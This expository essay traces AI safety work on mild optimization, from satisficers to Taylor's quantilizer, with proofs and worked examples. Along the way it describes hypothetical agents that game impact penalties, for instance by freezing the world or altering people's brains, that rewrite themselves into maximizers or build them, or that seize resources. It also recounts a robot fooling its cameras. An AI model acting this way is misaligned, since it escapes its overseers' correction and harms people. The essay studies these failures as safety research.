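Adding a deadline does not help. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Mickey wants the cauldron at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, so the goal concerns one small place and a short time. But a sensible agent never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a fact about the world, a principle known as Cromwell's rule. Its cameras may be faulty, or its memory of filling the cauldron may be wrong. One more bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so there can be an endless series of policies, each taking more effort than the last and scoring a little higher. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that wants only ten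 paperclips. *Superintelligence 12* explains that once the agent seems to have made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are ten to stopping.

This argument holds only if extra effort carries no penalty. Suppose the utility function subtracts 0.0001 for each bucket. Four buckets then score 0.999 − 0.0004 = 0.9986, while a flood of 1,000 buckets scores 0.9999 − 0.1 = 0.8999, so the agent stops at four. The penalty works only if it covers all the effort. If it counts the buckets the agent pours but not those its helpers pour, the agent can have its helpers cause the flood without penalty.

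The last version changes how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold, here 0.999. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1956 to explain how people decide when they lack the time and information to find the best option. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues note in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that Bostrom suggested it for AI.

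The threshold removes the endless series, because four buckets reach it and a fifth would not make the plan any more acceptable. Arbital therefore counts filling the cauldron with at least 95 percent probability as a true "task", meaning a goal an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a limited region of space and time, with limited effort.

### What a threshold lets through

A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. Flooding the room also has a probability above 0.999 of filling the cauldron, so the satisficer may do that. Taylor and colleagues give a similar case, which they say Bostrom acknowledges. Someone asks a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a threshold of a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, which would meet the threshold.

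People who satisfice rarely have this problem, because the first adequate option they find is usually ordinary and harmless. Someone who needs a flat, for example, takes the first one that is cheap and dry enough. Taylor and colleagues accept that a satisficing AI would work fine if it found easy strategies before extreme ones. Its safety therefore depends on the order in which it finds plans, which the threshold does not control.

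A real satisficing system would have some process for suggesting plans before it checks them against the threshold, and that process may rank them. Arbital's example is a planning step that tries to use as little disk space as possible. If "keep pouring" takes less space to store than "pour four buckets, check the level and shut down", the agent considers the flooding plan first and accepts it. A single maximizing step is enough to cause this, even if every later step only satisfices. Arbital suggests that such steps would be common, since at many points in a program it is as easy to take the highest-ranked candidate as a random good one.

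Arbital's *Other-izing* observes that a satisficer can also waste value by mixing a good plan with a small chance of doing something worthless. If the threshold is 0.95 and the plan is worth 0.98, the agent could choose the worthless action 3 percent of the time and still pass, since 0.97 × 0.98 is about 0.951. Designers of an otherwise well-behaved AI would find that disturbing.

### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

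The best-known argument against satisficers is several years older than the Arbital pages. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described an agent that values paperclips equally and has a threshold of 9. It is content once it is 90 percent sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Armstrong then compared two worlds:

E[U | some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | some agent satisfices U]

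The inequality holds because a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. Armstrong allowed an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. If a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold, it could instead rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the strategy to the new version. For a self-improving agent, the rewriting may be simpler. Armstrong concluded that unless designers can ban every variant of this trick, they should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

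The inequality shows that a satisficer is often allowed to become a maximizer, but not that it wants to or will. A satisficer has no preference between an expected 9 paperclips and an expected 900. One commenter asked whether it would be content to remain a satisficer if that already met its target. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would be enough to meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not be, since an agent content to stay as it was forever would never get anything done.

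A commenter called BruceyB then supplied a case where the satisficer has to change. Sally, whose threshold is 9, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. Before the toss she works out what she can expect:

As a satisficer, taking the 9: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

As a maximizer, waiting for the 10: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

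Only a maximizer would reach Sally's target, so she rewrites herself as one. BruceyB assumed that a satisficer takes the first acceptable prize, but the example also works without that assumption. If Sally chose between the two prizes at random, she would expect 8.75, still below her target.

Another commenter replied that she could avoid the rewriting by choosing a whole strategy, including "refuse the 9", before the toss, as agents do under updateless decision theory. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That seems to go too far because, as a commenter pointed out, the agent can still use its original rule to choose among strategies when several clear the threshold. It has to act like a maximizer only when no other strategy clears the threshold.

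The thread also exposed a confusion about what a satisficer is. Armstrong's agent applies its threshold to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. One commenter thought it more natural to cap the number of paperclips first and take the expectation afterwards:

Armstrong's satisficer: min(E[paperclips], 9)

The commenter's satisficer: E[min(paperclips, 9)]

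The second formula, which puts the threshold on the outcome, values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent makes nine paperclips instead. The agent also has no reason to turn itself into an unlimited paperclip maximizer. But it is still a maximizer with a bounded utility function, as Armstrong replied when another commenter proposed something similar. It has the same fault as the broomstick that scores 1 for a full cauldron, because it can always gain by making its nine paperclips a little more certain. Putting the threshold on the expectation instead produces an agent that tolerates wild gambles and extreme plans.

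Some commenters tried to repair the design. One reply argued that an agent required to keep its expected utility above the threshold forever would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching it, because its estimate could never fall without new information. Another commenter suggested that an agent with many separate targets would be safer, since a plan that satisfies hundreds of human concerns is less likely to ruin the remaining ones. Armstrong's model can represent many targets by using the worst-performing one as the score, but this does not address whether having more targets makes the agent safer. The suggestion amounts to making the goal cover more of what people value, which would help a maximizer too.

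The most practical version of the worry came from a commenter who thought Armstrong had misdescribed it. The commenter argued that a simple way to meet a target is often to build a "maximising resource-gathering minion", which may carry on unsupervised after the target is met. An agent with a modest target could do this without modifying itself, provided it had the means to build the minion.

Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or rewrite itself into versions, that think the same way in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is stable in its goal, because it would build only other agents that value paperclips. A satisficer is not stable in how it chooses, because it may approve of building a maximizer. Arbital calls it reflectively consistent, because it would also approve of building another satisficer.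 *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, a 2017 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a satisficer is not even consistent, because in some situations it prefers to become a maximizer. Sally is in one of those situations, so the post is right if consistency has to hold in every situation.

How serious this is depends on the system. Arbital allows that a satisficer might stay mild if it did all its reasoning with fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and if it built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. *Task AGI* describes "known-algorithm" AIs that modify themselves very weakly or not at all, and the argument about self-rewriting would be much weaker for these. But a system that writes software or designs machines would have plenty of chances to build a maximizer, whatever its own code.

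### Full coverage, limited optimization or low impact

Arbital concludes that the designers of a powerful agent apparently need at least one way to avoid edge instantiation, such as a utility function with "full coverage" of what people care about, limited optimization, or low impact.

The last item makes the list impossible to refute, since any successful design not already listed counts as another escape. The conclusion mainly adds a judgement about how hard the problem is. Arbital says that MIRI knew about edge instantiation but had no solution, and that the known approaches would take a great deal of work. A project that had merely heard of the problem would therefore do little better than one that had not. The broomstick example supports this only in part. It shows four natural repairs failing against an agent with almost unlimited means, and the person arguing that repairs fail came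 up with all four.

Paul Christiano, who had co-written another 2016 agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, preferred a different approach. In comments on Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he proposed that an AI asked to paint cars pink should treat the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. A person would reject a plan with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. Christiano thought it odd to start by solving the parts by hand, when researchers could treat the whole problem as one of learning and then concentrate on whatever proved difficult.

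He also described a real case he had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot instead held it far from the slot, at a point where it appeared to the cameras to be inside. As Christiano recalled, the researchers fixed this loophole in the learned goal by giving the system data on the position of the robot's joints, which apparently worked. Yudkowsky worried that simple repairs would work on weak systems and give false confidence about strong ones, though neither man had evidence about strong systems.

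Christiano's approach would reduce the need for a separate rule about stopping, provided the AI predicted approval accurately. However, predicted approval is also a score, and an agent that searches thousands of possible steps for the highest score will tend to find steps whose approval it overestimates.

### Painting one car pink

Arbital's *Mild optimization* defines the term with an example. If someone asks an advanced AI to paint one car pink, a mild optimizer paints one and stops, instead of filling galaxies with pink cars. It does not try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Arbital lists thirteen other names that people had suggested for the idea, including "soft optimization", "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

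Giving an AI a limited task does not guarantee mild optimization. Suppose an AI has the limited task of making one pink car, and scores 1 if there is at least one and 0 otherwise. More cars add nothing to its score, but an AI that maximizes this score would behave like the broomstick and turn all the matter it could reach into pink cars if that made it slightly more likely that at least one was pink. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), an agent that follows its preferences will use up all the energy in the universe.

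A low-impact agent tries to leave the rest of the world as it is. One way to build it is to subtract a penalty from the score for the task:

total score = u − μR

Here u is the bounded score for painting the car, R measures how much the agent changes everything else, and μ sets how much those changes count. The penalty may discourage the galaxy of pink cars. But once the car is pink and u is near its limit, almost the only way left to raise the total is to lower R, and the agent will keep trying because it is a maximizer. Yudkowsky mentions that it might freeze everything within reach to prevent change, or alter people's brains so that they do not notice the car.

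Taylor and colleagues describe a less obvious failure of such measures. In their example, an AI is told to build a house for someone while keeping its impact low. If the owner lives there for years, this will affect the local economy and the owner's career, and the measure counts these effects as impact. So the AI might get a better score by finishing the house and keeping the owner out.

A mild optimizer would search less intensely for ways to score well on a flawed measure of impact, so it would be less likely to find the flaw. But mildness alone does not guarantee a modest result. Arbital describes a hypothetical solution that took little effort to find and still covered galaxies in pink cars, perhaps because a machine that copies itself is easy to design and this one had no instruction to stop.

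| Property | What it limits | What can go wrong if the agent has only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Limited task | How much there is to achieve | It goes to extraordinary lengths to make success more certain |
| Low impact | Changes to the rest of the world | It finds strange ways to push the measured impact towards zero |
| Mild optimization | How hard the agent searches for a better score | It accepts an easy plan that has enormous effects |

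Arbital recommended giving an agent a small, achievable goal, a penalty for impact and no drive to perfect either one. It compared this combination to good practice in computer security, where engineers should try to make each part safe by itself, then assume that it contains a flaw and design the rest to be safe anyway. An agent with all three features seems much more likely to "just paint the damn car pink and then stop".

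### What a mild optimizer would have to do

The requirements for such an agent are scattered across several Arbital pages. They amount to five demands.

1. No drive to the extreme. The agent must not face an endless series of plans that each take more effort and score slightly better. This applies to every step of its reasoning as well as to its final choice. A maximizer with the cauldron goal fails here, even when the highest possible score is 1.

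2. No extreme plan let through. The agent must do more than allow ordinary plans. It has to exclude the extreme ones, or at least make them very unlikely. A satisficer fails here, because a flooded room clears its threshold.

3. Stability under self-change and delegation. The agent must not replace itself with a harder optimizer, build one, or set one going in its surroundings. A satisficer fails here too.

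4. An adjustable degree of mildness. Designers should be able to set how hard the agent tries, and the setting should last. A satisficer's threshold is a poor substitute. Lowering it from 0.999 to 0.95 lets in more plans and keeps none out.

5. Use by bounded agents. The rule must work for an agent with limited computing power. No real system can calculate the expected utility of every possible action, so strict maximization fails here as well. Satisficing does better, because the agent can stop once it has found one acceptable plan.

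*Other-izing* treats the last demand and the stability demand as a separate problem, that of finding a rule of choice other than maximizing or satisficing. It also rejects "meliorizing", in which an agent keeps its current policy until it finds a better one. A meliorizer might approve of a successor that also meliorizes, but it would also approve of becoming a maximizer if that had higher expected utility.

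Arbital describes stability as the key difficulty. Even a person who intends to avoid unreasonable effort may decide that the easiest option is to build an AI to do the work. A rule that measures only the agent's own effort would call this plan mild, even though the AI may optimize extremely hard. Arbital suggests that building a successor could count as mild to degree θ if the successor is itself mild to degree θ. Optimizers that arise as a side effect, inside the agent or in its environment, should also count against the agent.

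That would require a way to measure optimization wherever it happens, and Arbital does not offer one. Its thermostat example shows why this is hard. A thermostat pushes part of the world to a particular temperature, and a rule strict enough to forbid every such device would leave the agent able to do very little. A rule that permits thermostats needs a limit on how much more powerful a device may be.

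### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI set out a research programme on systems that resemble present-day machine learning, which Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch described in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The programme divided the work into specifying better goals and keeping systems safe when the goals are still wrong. Mild optimization was the seventh of its eight topics, after impact measures. A staff member presented the programme to a general audience at that year's EA Global conference, according to MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017).

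Taylor and colleagues asked how to design AI systems and objectives that "don't optimize more than they have to". They wanted a system to use enough resources to achieve its goal fairly well, with fairly high probability, through plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. In one of their examples, an AI told to make only 1,000 paperclips uses every trick it can think of to make sure that it has the right number and that its sensors are working.

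They observed that many existing AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack resources, and that designers will be able to rely on this less and less as the systems improve. Some chess programs are an exception, because programmers deliberately limit how far ahead they search so that people can enjoy playing against them. The real goal of challenging players without crushing them is hard to write down, so programmers weaken the search instead.

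Machine learning already had some similar techniques. In early stopping, engineers end a program's training before it fits the training data as closely as it could, because past some point a closer fit makes it worse on new data. Regularization, a broader family of methods, adds a penalty, often for complexity, to the quantity a system minimizes. A penalty on optimizing too hard would be a natural extension, but Taylor and her colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. Researchers had proposed related measures, such as a universal score for intelligence, but Taylor and her colleagues knew of nobody who had used one to restrain a system.

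Early stopping is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because engineers stop the training from outside and can check the result against held-out data. An agent acting in the world would have to restrain itself, and nobody has a held-out set of true values to check it against.

The agenda proposed several lines of work. In one, researchers would look for a penalty on displays of high intelligence that leads a system to reach its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than merely making it stupid. In another, they would build environments like old Atari games, with glitches that an especially clever sequence of actions could exploit, and test which methods score well without using the glitches. These tests would provide a kind of evidence that the cauldron example could not. Arbital's discussion was more doubtful about experiments. It predicted that self-replacement and accidental optimizers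 would be hard to reproduce in the machine learning of the time, and that progress would come mainly from mathematical analysis of idealized agents with unlimited computing power.

Taylor and colleagues also wanted to extend the quantilizer, a design Taylor had published in 2015, in which an agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference set of actions. They linked mild optimization to the eighth topic, how to remove an AI's incentives to gain resources and resist correction. If researchers could build a system that did not modify itself or hand its computation to the outside world, they might tune its abilities until it could achieve good-enough results and no more. They would then not need to worry that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing when it had the chance.

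## The quantilizer, 2015 to 2016

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a research fellow at MIRI, the year before that agenda came out. She posted an early version of the argument online on 28 September 2015, according to the topic page *Quantilization*. In November, MIRI announced the full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, in *New paper*. Taylor was to present it at a workshop of AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists it among the workshop's papers.

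The paper's abstract gives the example of a maximizer asked to win money in the stock market, with a utility function that takes no account of whether it accidentally causes a crash. If the most profitable series of trades happens to cause one, the maximizer will carry it out. The designers do have information about how people normally trade, which the maximizer ignores. Ordinary trades seldom cause crashes, even if nobody can write down what makes a trade dangerous.

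Taylor's agent considers what a trader might plausibly do, works out which of those actions would earn the most, and picks at random from the best few percent. MIRI describes this as a formalization of satisficing, but unlike a threshold, the design also fixes how often the agent will pick each action.

### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a utility function U, a base distribution γ and a number q between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses an action in four steps.

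1. It starts from γ, which gives every action a probability. MIRI suggests that γ might weight each action by how likely a human would be to perform it.
2. It works out the expected utility of each action and ranks them from highest to lowest.
3. It goes down the ranking, adding up the probabilities under γ, and stops when the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent keeps only as much of that action's probability as it needs.
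4. It picks one of the actions it has kept, at random, in proportion to the probability it has kept for each.

The name comes from "quantile", a cut-off that separates a given fraction of a distribution from the rest. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent of γ and a 0.01-quantilizer from the top 1 percent. These are fractions of probability, so each may contain one very common action or thousands of rare ones.

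If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then:

Q(a) = γ(a) / q, if a ranks above the cut-off

Q(a) = (q − total γ of the actions above a) / q, if the cut-off falls on a

Q(a) = 0, if a ranks below the cut-off

The manager of the telephone helpline could use this method. Suppose she bases γ on what managers of other helplines have done, and adds the option of changing nothing. Suppose also that one in a hundred of those managers has cut callers off.

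| Plan | Probability under γ | Expected calls closed (U) | Expected problems solved (V) | Probability for a 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut callers off | 0.01 | 900 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Install the new system | 0.09 | 70 | 55 | 0.45 |
| Train the staff | 0.30 | 60 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Change nothing | 0.60 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

The top two plans account for 0.10 of the 0.20 probability that the quantilizer keeps, and the other 0.10 comes from the plan to train the staff. Dividing each amount by 0.2 gives the last column. On average the 0.2-quantilizer solves 49.75 problems a day, while copying other managers solves about 44 and maximizing U solves none.

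At q = 1 the agent draws from all of γ, so it imitates the other managers. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer. In the helpline example it becomes one at q = 0.01, because cutting callers off fills the entire top 1 percent. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, however, it never goes beyond the actions that γ includes, no matter how small q is. Carey (2019) states in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as q approaches 0, a quantilizer chooses the best action among those to which γ gives some probability.

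The definition also needs a rule for ties, since several actions may have the same expected utility at the cut-off. Taylor's paper and Carey's let the designer put tied actions in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ. If two tied actions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 under γ, and the agent has room for another 0.1, it takes 0.075 from the first and 0.025 from the second. The choice of rule doesn't affect the guarantee that follows.

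### The limit on hidden costs

The guarantee comes from the division by q. An action above the cut-off becomes exactly 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. The action on the cut-off gains at most that much, and everything below it drops to zero. So for every action a:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning some harm from action a that U leaves out. The designers do not need to know c, but it must never be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives:

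Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution γ. So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ, which means at most 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The proof needs c to be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

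There are two natural ways to define the cost. In Taylor's early post, she suggested measuring how much worse an action is than doing nothing, by the designers' true values, and counting the cost as zero if the action is better. With this definition, the guarantee limits the harm the agent does. The cost can also be the amount by which U overstates V, so that c = U − V. If k is the average overstatement under γ, and U never understates V, then:

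E[V] for the quantilizer ≥ E[U] for the quantilizer − k/q

For the helpline, the average overstatement under γ is 19.35 calls. The upper bound for q = 0.2 is five times that, or 96.75, and the quantilizer's actual average is 56.75. Most of this overstatement comes from the 5 percent chance of cutting callers off.

The same inequality limits the chance of any kind of disaster. If c is 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. So if an ordinary trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates traders has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance in a single choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good one without inspecting any, while someone who searches hard for the most extreme apple may end up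 choosing only among bad ones.

A quantilizer is therefore at least easier to adjust than a satisficer, whose threshold allows extreme plans wherever designers set it. Suppose human traders cause an average of $1,000 of hidden damage a year, and a regulator will tolerate $20,000 from a machine that chooses a single trading plan for the year. Then q can be as low as 1,000/20,000 = 0.05. This calculation needs an estimate of the average damage that people cause, which is much easier to get than a list of everything that might go wrong, though it may still be hard to get if the damage consists of rare catastrophes.

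### A thousand equally likely actions

A simple example reaches the bound exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each with probability 0.001 under γ, and q = 0.01. The top 1 percent consists of ten actions, and the quantilizer picks each with probability 0.1. The highest-scoring action has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other 999 have none.

Expected cost under γ: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

Expected cost for the 0.01-quantilizer: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

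Expected cost for the maximizer: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

The quantilizer's expected cost is exactly 100 times that of γ, the most the guarantee allows. The maximizer's cost is 1,000 times that of γ, a ratio that depends only on the number of actions. With a million equally likely actions and the same average cost of 1 under γ, the best-scoring action could have a cost of a million. The maximizer would always take that action, while the 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost would still be 100.

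This is the worst case for the quantilizer. If the bad action ranked eleventh, the quantilizer would never pick it. If every action had a hidden cost of 1, the quantilizer's expected cost would be 1, the same as drawing from γ. Its expected cost is 100 here only because the harm lies among the highest-scoring actions, as the argument about edge instantiation predicts.

The expected cost of 100 comes from a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000. That might be acceptable if the loss is money the agent's owner can afford, but few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe. In such cases the designers need a larger q, or a base distribution in which the bad action is much rarer than one in a thousand.

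### Why no other rule does better under the same limit

Imitating γ is safer than using a quantilizer, so the guarantee alone would not be a strong reason to use one. Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all rules whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative cost function.

The proof has two steps. Suppose that a rival rule, P, meets the requirement, but makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Take the cost function that is 1 for a* and 0 for everything else. The expected cost of P is then P(a*), and the expected cost of γ is γ(a*), so P costs more than 1/q times as much as γ. This contradicts the requirement. So any rule that meets it must obey the same cap as the quantilizer:

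P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q, for every action a

The rival must distribute a total probability of 1 without giving any action more than the cap. It gets the highest expected utility by giving the best action as much as the cap allows, then the second-best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

In the example with 1,000 actions, the cap is a probability of 0.1 per action, so no rule with the same protection can score higher on U than one that gives 0.1 to each of the top ten. A rule that gave the top action 0.2 would score slightly higher, but its expected cost would be 200 if the cost fell on that action.

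The theorem assumes that costs are never negative and that the agent makes one choice, which may be a whole policy. Most importantly, it assumes that the rule must protect against every cost function, as if the designers had no idea which actions might be harmful. Designers usually know something about this. If the helpline manager realizes that cutting callers off is useless, she can delete that plan, and a 0.2-quantilizer on the remaining three would solve about 52 problems a day instead of 49.75. So the theorem supports quantilizing as a defence against costs that designers cannot identify, but not as a substitute for trying to identify costs.

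Carey restates the theorem for agents that learn from demonstrations, with γ as the distribution of the demonstrators' actions. His version adds that a rule can perform arbitrarily badly if it gives any probability to an action that never occurs under γ, because the demonstrations contain no information about that action's hidden cost.

Carey applies the example to a more obvious design, in which an agent adds a bonus for resembling human behaviour to its score and picks the action with the highest total. All 1,000 actions are equally likely under γ, so they all get the same bonus. The agent therefore picks the top one, as a maximizer would, and incurs a loss of 1,000. The possible loss grows without limit as the number of possible actions does. Choosing at random protects a quantilizer because it never puts too much probability on one action.

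### An adversary who sets the costs

In a second post, which *Quantilization* dates to 9 January 2016, Taylor presented quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. In her model, U is an estimate of V that is fairly accurate for actions people usually take. The designers know that U is off by no more than k on average under γ, but they do not know for which actions U is too high.

The choice then becomes a game between the agent and an adversary. The agent announces the probability of picking each action. The adversary sees these probabilities and assigns a hidden cost to each action, with an average under γ of at most k. The agent wants the probabilities that leave it with the most V under the worst costs the adversary can assign.

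The adversary does best by putting the whole cost on an action that the agent is unusually likely to take compared with γ. Because that action is rare under γ, its cost can be very large without raising the average cost under γ above k. If the agent is 1/q times as likely to take the action as it would be under γ, the expected loss is k/q. If the agent draws from γ itself, the expected loss is at most k.

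For example, suppose 1,000 actions score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 on U, and the average hidden cost is k = 1.

| Rule | Actions it picks from | Average U | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from γ (q = 1) | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

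The 0.1-quantilizer has a better guarantee than the 0.01-quantilizer, because going from the top 100 actions to the top ten adds 45 points to the average score but 90 to the possible loss. The best fraction here is about 0.045, or 45 actions, which guarantees about 956. If the proxy were less accurate, with k = 10, the best fraction would be about 0.14, so designers should optimize less hard for a measure they trust less.

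Taylor let the agent decline to act, for a payoff of zero. She showed that if it does act, its best strategy in this game is always a quantilizer for some value of q. If even the best quantilizer cannot guarantee more than zero, as happens here when k is 600, the agent should do nothing.

In most situations, nobody deliberately places hidden costs where they do the most damage. If the errors in U are random, a quantilizer gives up some value to protect against a threat that doesn't exist. But searching for high scores partly has the same effect as an adversary, since an action can score high either because it is good or because U overrates it. The game shows what the agent can be sure of if the designers know only k, but not how often overrated actions come out on top, which depends on the proxy and the range of options.

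### Extreme options and ordinary ones

The quantilizer addresses edge instantiation by using scores only to rank actions. A 0.2-quantilizer cuts callers off 5 percent of the time, whether doing so closes 900 calls a day or 900 million. Shrinking the smiles also raises the score, but it cannot raise that option's probability above γ(a)/q. The quantilizer therefore has no reason to keep improving a plan that already ranks above the cut-off.

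This alone would not exclude the extreme plans, since they rank at the top, but γ makes them unlikely. The extremes in Arbital's hypothesis look weird to people, and a distribution based on what humans do gives weird actions little probability almost by definition. Suppose one person in 100,000 would flood the room when asked to fill a cauldron. A 0.01-quantilizer that imitates people would flood it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

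An unforeseen maximum can be an ordinary action, and the quantilizer gives less protection when it is. The office manager's software ordered noodles in peanut sauce because they were slightly cheaper than soup. If 5 percent of ordinary lunch orders are for those noodles, and they are among the cheapest options, a 0.1-quantilizer will order them half the time. It will never order poison or spend the budget on an army of cooks, but the danger here was a common lunch order. The designers can lower the risk only by raising q or by basing γ on people who know about the allergy.

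As the helpline example showed, the guarantee can even be empty. If an action's probability under γ is at least q, the cap on its probability is 1 or more, so the quantilizer may choose the action with certainty. The bound on the expected cost still holds, but only because people were already incurring a large part of that cost.

The cap applies to good surprises too. If a researcher would think of a harmless new cure once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates researchers will propose it at most once in 10,000. MIRI accepts this, writing that agents that avoid maximally good strategies would probably reduce both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human AI. A quantilizer is likely to find an unforeseen option only if the option is uncommon rather than extremely rare. It can still improve considerably on typical human work, because in many jobs the best 1 percent of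 what people do is much better than the average.

### Cancer, resources and delegation

In one example from MIRI's announcement, an AI whose goal is to reduce the cancer rate could do so by increasing the rate of another terminal illness, since people who die of that illness will not develop cancer. If the base distribution γ gives this plan a tiny probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, even though the flawed goal ranks it highly.

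The same reasoning applies to seizing resources. Many researchers expect powerful agents to do this whatever their final goals, because money, computers and energy help with nearly everything, so a quantilizer may well rank such plans near the top. But if seizing resources is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will seldom do it. The designers do not have to define "resources" or "seizing", which would be difficult, as long as the people whose behaviour they copy rarely do so.

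MIRI also uses γ to answer the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Building a maximizer is one of the actions a quantilizer ranks, and the quantilizer can make it at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. MIRI is right to claim only that a quantilizer can potentially avoid the problem, because the protection depends on people almost never delegating work to powerful optimizers. If one trader in 200 would let such a program do the trading, and this would be among the most profitable choices, a 0.01-quantilizer would do it half the time.

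The cap also applies only to the final choice, so the parts of the system that predict outcomes and search for good actions could still contain a harder optimizer.

Taylor's paper also proposes targeted-impact quantilization, which is meant to capture more of the benefits of maximizing without a matching increase in harm. Designers require the agent to have a low impact only within a chosen domain. For example, they might require a trading system to affect market prices no more than a human trader would, while allowing it to save its owners a great deal of money. Unlike a general penalty on impact, this would not penalize the task's intended effects. But designers must decide in advance where the dangerous effects will be, which is the sort of foresight the basic quantilizer was not supposed to need.

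### The limits that Taylor identified

MIRI's announcement says plainly that quantilization is no "magic bullet" and lists three weaknesses from the paper.

The method depends heavily on how designers specify the base distribution γ. If γ often includes harmful actions, the quantilizer can make them up to 1/q times as common without violating the theorem. Human behaviour is the obvious basis for γ, but an engineer would have to build the distribution from limited observations or from a model that predicts what people would do. Any error in that model changes the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

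Designers with a good imitator may be able to sample easily from a base distribution that is hard to write down. They can then approximate a quantilizer by drawing many actions, scoring them all, and picking at random from the best. Getting one action from the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws, so a 0.01-quantilizer needs about 100 and a one-in-a-million quantilizer about a million. A simpler method, which keeps only the best of n draws, later became common with language models. In 2015 all this was theoretical, and *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer more as a tool for exploring solutions than as a practical design.

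Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The guarantee for a single choice does not fully carry over to a long series of separate choices, so a system that trades every minute might need a different analysis from one that picks a trading plan once a year.

The remaining weakness appears when ordinary actions have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor's early post explains how this might happen. Small actions can have enormous consequences years later. People cannot predict these consequences, so for them the possible good and bad outcomes roughly cancel out. An agent that could predict them might see that nearly everything people do will turn out either very well or very badly.

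Suppose that half of all ordinary actions are worth +1,000 to the designers in the long run and half are worth −1,000. Somebody who draws from γ gets zero on average. But if cost means the harm compared with doing nothing, the average cost under γ is 500, and the guarantee for a 0.01-quantilizer allows an expected cost of 50,000, although no action here can cost more than 1,000. If U favours the actions that turn out badly, the whole of the top 1 percent might consist of them, and the agent would get −1,000 every time, without the good actions that balance the bad ones in human behaviour. Taylor left open how large this problem is in practice.

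## Objections to the quantilizer, 2016 to 2022

The researchers who had asked for mild optimization cautiously welcomed the quantilizer. On Arbital it appeared as a "weird idea" that might be incremental progress towards a mild optimizer that stays mild. Its advantage was stability, because a satisficer may meet its criterion just as well by rewriting itself as a maximizer or building one, which is not true of a quantilizer.

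One reservation was that a quantilizer would rarely bring about good outcomes that are very unlikely by default. Arbital's version of the quantilizer ranks outcomes instead of actions. The agent considers the outcomes that could occur if it did nothing, and aims for somewhere in the top 1 percent of them without trying to bring about any particular one. Suppose that malaria has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out within twenty years if the agent does nothing. This 0.01-quantilizer would eradicate malaria with a probability of at most 1 in 100, even if it knew an easy way to do it.

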